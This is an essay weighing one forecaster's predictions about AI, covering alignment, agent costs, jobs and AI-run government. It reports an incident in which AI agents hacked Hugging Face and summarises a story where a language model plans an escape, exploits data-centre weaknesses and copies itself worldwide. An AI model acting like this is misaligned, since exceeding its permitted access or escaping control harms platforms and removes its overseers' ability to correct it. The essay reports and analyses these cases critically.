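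The fifth stage connects games directly to the brain through implants such as Neuralink's. Rosa expected the result to be indistinguishable from reality, but it isn't yet known whether he was right. He also expected people to move most of their experiences into simulations, while the physical world became a vast centre for computing and manufacturing. He set no separate date for this change, which would require people to prefer living that way as well as the technology to make it possible.

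### Are stronger models easier to align?

In the 2024 list, Rosa expected that more powerful models would be easier to align with human values than weaker ones. He added that he did not expect the orthogonality thesis to hold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis is that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A very capable system might therefore pursue something people find worthless.

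Rosa put the two claims together, but he could win the bet and still be wrong about the thesis. Bostrom's claim concerns which minds are possible. If developers found it easy to give powerful models good values, that would show their training methods worked, but a different method might still produce an equally intelligent system with terrible goals. To refute the thesis, Rosa would need a reason why intelligence itself rules out such goals, and the list doesn't include one.

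The bet is easier to test. It has some support, because the coding agents of 2026 do what users ask far more reliably than those that frustrated Rosa in June 2025. A model that understands a request better is less likely to cause harm by misunderstanding it. But understanding what people want depends partly on capability, and a model can understand their wishes and still act against them.

But after Wiblin recorded his assessment, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Weaker agents could hardly have done this, so greater ability can make an alignment failure more serious.

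The bet remains open, though the incident counts against any assumption that models will behave well because they are capable. It also makes Rosa's 2023 remark about billions of uncontrollable agents look more relevant than his comparison with a meteor. But one incident doesn't show that alignment gets harder as models improve, since weaker models might have done the same if they had been skilled enough.

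### The two stories

Rosa has also written fiction in which AI escapes control. He published *My Unexpected Emergence* (Rosa, 2023), which he labelled a "fictional mini-story", a month after the Forbes interview. In it, a language model becomes aware of itself while answering a prompt, but realises that the awareness will vanish when the answer ends. It finds a scratchpad where it can save notes, which gives it a continuous memory. Over several weeks it plans an escape, then exploits weaknesses in the data centre and copies itself around the world. The plot depends on the model's lack of memory, a problem GoodAI was trying to fix at the time.

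The second story appeared on 9 February 2026. It opens with one of Karel's servers, which kept running for 47 days after the last human died and "wasn't idle". The apocalypse in the story begins the day after publication, on Tuesday 10 February.

That is the only exact date Rosa has attached to a catastrophe, but it shouldn't be counted as a failed forecast because it comes from a 2023 story. A storyteller may choose an outcome because it is frightening or interesting, without claiming that it will happen or is likely to. The story shows that Rosa could imagine in some detail how an AI might escape, but not how likely he thought an escape was. The only direct evidence of that is what he told Forbes.

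### Rosa beside other forecasters

Rosa attached no probabilities to the predictions in his lists, so it isn't clear whether he was as sure about chips with frozen weights as he was about GPT-5. He also avoids a risk that forecasters take when they give probabilities, such as a 30 percent chance of general AI by a certain year. Others can compare many such estimates with what happens and see whether the forecaster tends to be overconfident.

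Rosa's reluctance to name a year is understandable, given how quickly opinion has changed. Wiblin recorded a video about why many experts' estimates for general AI had moved later, but the estimates were already shifting again by the time he published it. In July 2026 he gave his own updated timelines and described four disagreements that lead forecasters to different dates. One is about how much the gap between clean tasks and messy real-world work matters. Wiblin thought the year's evidence of acceleration was impressive but less decisive than it first looked.

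Rosa has said a lot about what language models lack, above all the ability to keep learning, but he has not said how long he expects that ability to take to develop, or whether it would be enough for general AI.

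## What Rosa expects AI to do to work, prices and society

Rosa set no date for general AI, but in *Solo creators enhanced by a legion of AI agents* (Rosa, 2024) he predicted that everyone would be able to hire AI agents from the cloud within five years, or by March 2029. He thought there might then be no need to hire people, because agents would cost less than employees, be more loyal, have no egos and not negotiate their salaries.

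His example was making a game by describing it to an AI agent, the second stage of his forecast for games. The agent would ask about anything the description left out and, if the job was large, bring in other agents temporarily. The finished game would arrive within seconds or minutes, and the person would play it, ask for changes and play again. Rosa expected a new age of "massively productive solo creators" who no longer need a team. He expected them to still spend time with other people because they enjoy it.

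The forecast about access has largely come true. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI let the 3.2 million users of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, run agents for $23 a month. The forecast about hiring is harder to fulfil, because an agent has to do the whole job well and cheaply enough to make an employee unnecessary. Rosa wrote in 2024 that the agents of the time could not replace human labour, but he expected their limits to disappear in the near future.

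### The price of an hour's work

Rosa supported the forecast with a rough calculation. The average Czech worker earned 350 CZK (about $16) an hour, while an agent thinking at a million tokens an hour would cost 44 CZK ($2), about one-eighth as much.

The comparison assumes that an hour of the agent's work is as good as an hour of the worker's. It also assumes that a million tokens cost $2, that the agent uses only a million an hour, and that nobody has to supervise it. If someone on the average wage spends 15 minutes checking each hour of the agent's work, the cost of that hour rises from $2 to $6. If the checking takes about 52 minutes, the agent costs as much as the worker.

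Documented costs from 2026 make it possible to redo the calculation. In *Moonlight & Mayhem*, Willison (2026) gives the cost of the better of the two raccoon games he had AI build from a single prompt. The agents worked for 52 minutes and used about 33 million tokens, which would have cost $23.28 at OpenAI's full prices. According to The Next Web, Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, ran about 100 coding agents for 30 days. They used 603 billion tokens at a cost of $1.3 million, which OpenAI paid. Without the faster, more expensive mode he used, the cost would have been about $300,000.

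The table converts these bills into hourly costs, on the assumption that Steinberger's agents ran day and night.

| Case | Price per million tokens | Tokens per hour | Cost per hour | Compared with the $16 wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa's example, 2024 | $2.00 | 1 million | $2 | 0.13 times |
| Raccoon game, 2026 | $0.70 | 38 million | $27 | 1.7 times |
| One of Steinberger's agents, fast mode | $2.16 | 8.4 million | $18 | 1.1 times |
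| One of Steinberger's agents, standard mode | $0.50 | 8.4 million | $4 | 0.26 times |

Rosa's price was about right or even too high, but he badly underestimated how many tokens an agent would use. Nearly all the tokens in the raccoon game were cached input, text the model had already processed, which OpenAI bills at a large discount. Agents use so much of it that they can cost more per hour than a Czech worker even when each token is cheap.

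But hourly cost is a poor comparison, because the agents get far more done in an hour. For $23.28, an employer could buy about an hour and a half of a Czech worker's time, and hardly anyone could build a working game with its own artwork that quickly. Rosa compared whole jobs in his June 2025 diary, where he wrote that spending $100 a day on tokens is cheap if the AI delivers what would take him two weeks. Two weeks at the average Czech wage cost about $1,270, or nearly 13 times as much. His $100 was realistic for a heavy user. In *Setting a custom price for a model in AgentsView*, Willison shows a log in which his agents cost $77.72 on one day in June 2026.

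The weak point is the "if", and Rosa added that the agents were "not quite there yet". Even the raccoon game needed some supervision. The agents had looked at screenshots but missed the giant black sphere over each raccoon's head. Willison noticed the problem and fixed it with two short prompts. A mistake that isn't visible on the screen, such as a security hole, would take longer to find.

### Cheap and expensive intelligence

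Rosa (2024) looked at prices more carefully that November in *How Much Will Intelligence Cost in the Future?* He defined intelligence as the ability to solve intellectual tasks and considered only inference, the running of trained models. Token prices were falling faster than almost any other prices in technology, and he thought basic intelligence might eventually cost little more than the energy and materials used to produce it.

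He gave two reasons why this might not happen to all AI. Chips could stay scarce, which would push prices up. Or a company could develop a model so much better than the rest that it could charge a premium until competitors caught up. If a future GPT-6 matched highly skilled people, he argued, its owner would charge according to the value it created rather than $10 per million tokens. In time the premium model would become a commodity too, and a better one would replace it at the top.

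This argument undermines his earlier cost example, because the eightfold saving depends on competition as well as on how good the agents are. If an agent can do an hour of a Czech worker's job with a million tokens, that work is worth up to $16 to the employer. A seller without competitors could therefore charge $15 instead of $2, and the employer would still save money. The worker would lose the job either way, but nearly all the savings would go to the AI company. Once a second company offered an equally good agent, the two would undercut each other and the price would fall towards the cost of running the model.

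In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Evans says token prices fall between the same limits, what it costs to run a model and what customers gain from using it. He thinks prices are heading towards the lower limit because several companies use mostly the same science and data and get similar results.

Prices in 2026 support the general pattern but not Rosa's example of GPT-6. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and the input price was exactly the figure Rosa had ruled out. OpenAI lists the less powerful GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10, a fifth of Astra's prices. Rosa's claim applied only to a model that matched highly skilled people, and Astra does so in only some kinds of work, so its price doesn't fully refute him. It does suggest that competition limits what a company can charge even for a very capable model.

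*The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports data from the payments company Ramp that show the same thing over time. The average price that US businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. Anthropic's average price jumped when it released Fable 5, and OpenAI's jumped with GPT-5.6 Sol, but both came down again. Rosa had predicted such temporary premiums. Part of the fall came from customers moving to cheaper models, which many found good enough. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, would like business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens, which would make it easier to charge by value.

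Rosa also thought demand for inference would be infinite, unlike demand for food or entertainment, which is limited by people's time. Demand has grown. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while usage rose by 450 percent. At those rates, spending almost tripled. But budgets have limited some companies' spending. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month, and Ramp's heaviest spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August 2026.

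### When people become the bottleneck

Rosa explained to Kabát in late 2024 why he considered it inevitable that AI would replace human workers. His argument has four steps:

- AI will surpass people in intellectual work, and they will be no more able to compete with it than horses could with trucks.
- People who use AI tools will remain employable only until their own limits become the bottleneck.
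- Businesses will then have to choose machines over people to stay competitive.
- Without salaries people will have no purchasing power, and the traditional economy might collapse.

Suppose a job takes ten hours, and AI cuts nine of them to almost nothing. The person doing the remaining hour becomes the bottleneck, because no improvement in the other nine can make the job more than ten times faster. A competitor that doesn't need the person has no such limit. But as long as the job requires that hour of human work, the person can complete ten times as many jobs as before and may earn more. Rosa's third step therefore works only if AI can also do the last hour well enough.

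Economists' best objection is that people could keep working even if AI were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in one hour an AI system can write 100 reports or handle 20 complaints, while a person can write one report or handle two complaints. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to handle one complaint it could write five reports, while the person could write only half a report. If computing power is limited, it makes sense to have the AI write reports and the person handle complaints. In *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, Serôdio looks at how firms work and similarly argues that human labour can still matter because people are different from AI, even if they are no better at any cognitive task.

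The reply is that comparative advantage gives people something useful to do but doesn't guarantee a wage they can live on. The AI in the example needs six minutes to handle the two complaints that take a person an hour. If the AI costs $200 an hour, the person's hour is worth up to $20, but if the AI costs $10 an hour, that falls to $1. So the cheap intelligence that Rosa hoped for would push wages down, while scarce and expensive computing power would protect them.

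Horses illustrate the reply well. A horse could still pull a cart after trucks arrived, but its work was no longer worth the cost of keeping it. The comparison is weaker in other ways, because people can own property and vote, and they may prefer some services because another person provides them. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* points out that before industrialisation, customers knew the weaver or baker personally and valued that connection. Work valued for this reason might survive even if machines could copy the product.

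Rosa's last step, from lost wages to a collapsing economy, is the least convincing. When a machine replaces a worker, the worker's lost income goes to the machine's owner or, through lower prices, to customers. Businesses that sell to wage earners could fail, especially if the change is fast, but owners could still spend or invest the money. Rosa (2025) himself imagines something like this in *Law, Order, and UBI in 2050*, where AI-run corporations trade with one another, apart from the human economy. Such an economy could grow even if most people had no share in it.

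The more serious problem is who gets the income and whether anyone else can influence that. Rosa asked in the interview what leverage unemployable people would have. Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* (2025) notes that workers won higher wages and shorter hours because companies and governments needed them, and warns that AI could remove the incentive to invest in people, much as oil wealth has done in some countries. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* is more optimistic. It suggests that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, and that property rights would probably change a great deal along the way. That is possible, but being able to provide for everyone doesn't by itself give AI's owners a reason to do so.

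Kabát also asked whether people without work would become bored and turn to vice, and compared them to bonobos that have everything they need and harm one another in their spare time. Rosa agreed that people are still very similar to bonobos, and thought that institutions to restrain people would matter even more in a world without work.

### Jobs and one-person companies in 2026

Employment has grown in some occupations that people expected AI to shrink. Rogelberg reports figures from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. AI could automate 86 percent of customer service tasks, yet the number of call centre workers in the Philippines nearly doubled in a decade. The number of US radiologists grew by 10 percent. Slok attributes the growth to cheaper services attracting more customers. These figures show that automating tasks needn't reduce employment, but they are weak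 evidence about the effects of AI agents, which couldn't do much for most of that decade.

The clearest productivity gains are in software. The Next Web compares the output of a team of three using Steinberger's agents to that of a mid-sized engineering organisation. Each person produces far more, but the cost of computing makes the savings less clear. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, said his team's computing cost far more than its employees.

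If Rosa is right, labour's share of income, the part that workers receive as pay, should fall. Pay is already a small share of costs at a few companies. Willison describes Spawn, a service where users make games by chatting with an AI character, which is close to the game maker Rosa imagined in 2024. Agents now develop Spawn itself, using more than $3 million of tokens a month. That is 30 times its payroll, so staff receive about 3 percent of the combined spending. Spawn is an extreme case, and some of what it spends on tokens ends up as wages at AI and chip companies. Bain expects a more ordinary future company to spend 70 percent of its operating budget on people and 30 percent on tokens.

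Solo founders are the best evidence for Rosa's forecast. Nolan (2026), in *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams*, describes how Maor Shlomo built Base44, a tool for making software by describing it, in four months without employees. It earned nearly $1.5 million within a month of its launch in February 2025, and the website company Wix bought it for $80 million that June. Dana Snyder, who has no technical background, used AI to build a fundraising platform for nonprofits in six months and is still her company's only full-time employee.

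Both cases also show why people still need other people. Shlomo had to set an alarm every two or three hours at night to check his servers. He shut down his customer support bot after two weeks because he needed to read the complaints himself, and he sold the company partly because he lacked the marketing skills to make it global. J.P. Eggers of New York University had business students try to build startups with AI agents. The agents did separate tasks well, but no one on the teams had the specialised knowledge to judge all of the agents' work. Eggers also noted that running agents all the time can cost nearly as much as the salaries they replace.

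The number of one-person businesses is weak evidence of AI's effect. The US Census Bureau counted 29.8 million companies without employees, but that figure is from 2022, before useful agents existed, and new companies had already been getting smaller for about 20 years. Rosa's own companies had more than 100 people in both May 2024 and September 2025. His forecast runs until 2029. By late 2026, AI had made it possible to start some companies alone, but companies in general still needed to hire people.

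### AI in government and control of the machines

Rosa's answer to the loss of wages is for the state to use AI to provide for people. In *State AI*, Rosa (2024) proposed replacing politicians, bureaucracies and agencies with an AI system. Citizens would vote only on their values and the outcomes they want, and the system would devise the policies. It would start as an adviser, then gain limited power to carry out some decisions, and finally manage most of the government, with people overseeing the key decisions. It would also use the country's natural resources to make free goods and services. Rosa compared the system to the sun, which provides energy without charging anyone. The "AI states" he mentioned to Kabát would work the same way, and he noted that people were already discussing universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a response to the loss of wages.

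Governments usually pay for such programmes with taxes, and taxes on wages would bring in little if few people worked. In Rosa's essay about 2050, which he first wrote for a magazine in 2023, the state needs no taxes because it uses its land and materials, together with AI and robots, to produce what people need. The state would still have to buy or build data centres, chips and robots. Rosa lists capital as one of the main remaining constraints but doesn't explain how states would get enough of it.

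A reader of the essay asked why oligarchs would give up power over their factories. An unsigned reply, apparently from Rosa, says that change has to come from voters, and that politicians and owners will have to act once about 30 percent of people have lost their jobs to AI, "unless they want to face a pitchfork revolution". The reply gives no basis for the 30 percent, but the timing matters because most people would still have jobs at that point and could strike. If nothing changed until employers needed almost nobody, people would have only their votes and the threat of revolt.

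Rosa later softened the plan for government. He told Kabát that he didn't mean software that replaces politicians, although he had proposed that a few months earlier. He now spoke of decentralised systems under democratic control that would take over certain state functions, and he argued that machines are much harder to corrupt or intimidate than people. Nobody can bribe a program, but whoever can change its instructions or weights can change its decisions, so the people operating it would face the temptation that officials face now.

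Readers of the *State AI* post raised this problem too. One asked who would control the system's creation, and another warned that an AI able to run a state could also take it over. Rosa, if the unsigned reply is his, admitted he had no good answer to the question of control. He wanted the system to be decentralised, transparent and open source, with voters able to withdraw their support at any time, and he wouldn't trust a single company to run it. Those safeguards don't address a takeover by the AI itself, since an AI that had seized power could ignore the votes.

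The first goal of the May 2024 manifesto *Society for Resilient Civilization* (Rosa, 2024) was also to prevent a monopoly. It calls for independent controls on the most important AI projects, support for open-source work, and plans to help people benefit from AI while it replaces their jobs. GoodAI's *Civilisational Resilience* (2024) announced a public meeting that October, where Rosa discussed whether AI could shape future models of governance.

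Open source solves only part of the problem, because people also need computers to run the software. Rosa had promised in the solo-creator post that a personal agent would maximise its user's freedom because "it has no other master". A reader replied that whoever controls computation would control everything else, and asked whether the future belonged to companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Rosa answered, "Yeah, I think this is true," and said he hoped there would be several ways to provide computation.

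The concession is hard to reconcile with an agent that no one else controls. When Anthropic decided that heavy use by agents cost too much, it stopped subscribers to two of its plans from running OpenClaw with Claude through their subscriptions, even though the program was still on their own computers.

Rosa may have conceded too much, though. Evans notes that TSMC has an effective monopoly on the most advanced chips but earned less than half as much as Apple last year. Controlling an essential input hasn't let it capture most of the value other companies create with its chips. But even without most of the profit, a company that nobody can replace could still decide who gets computing power.
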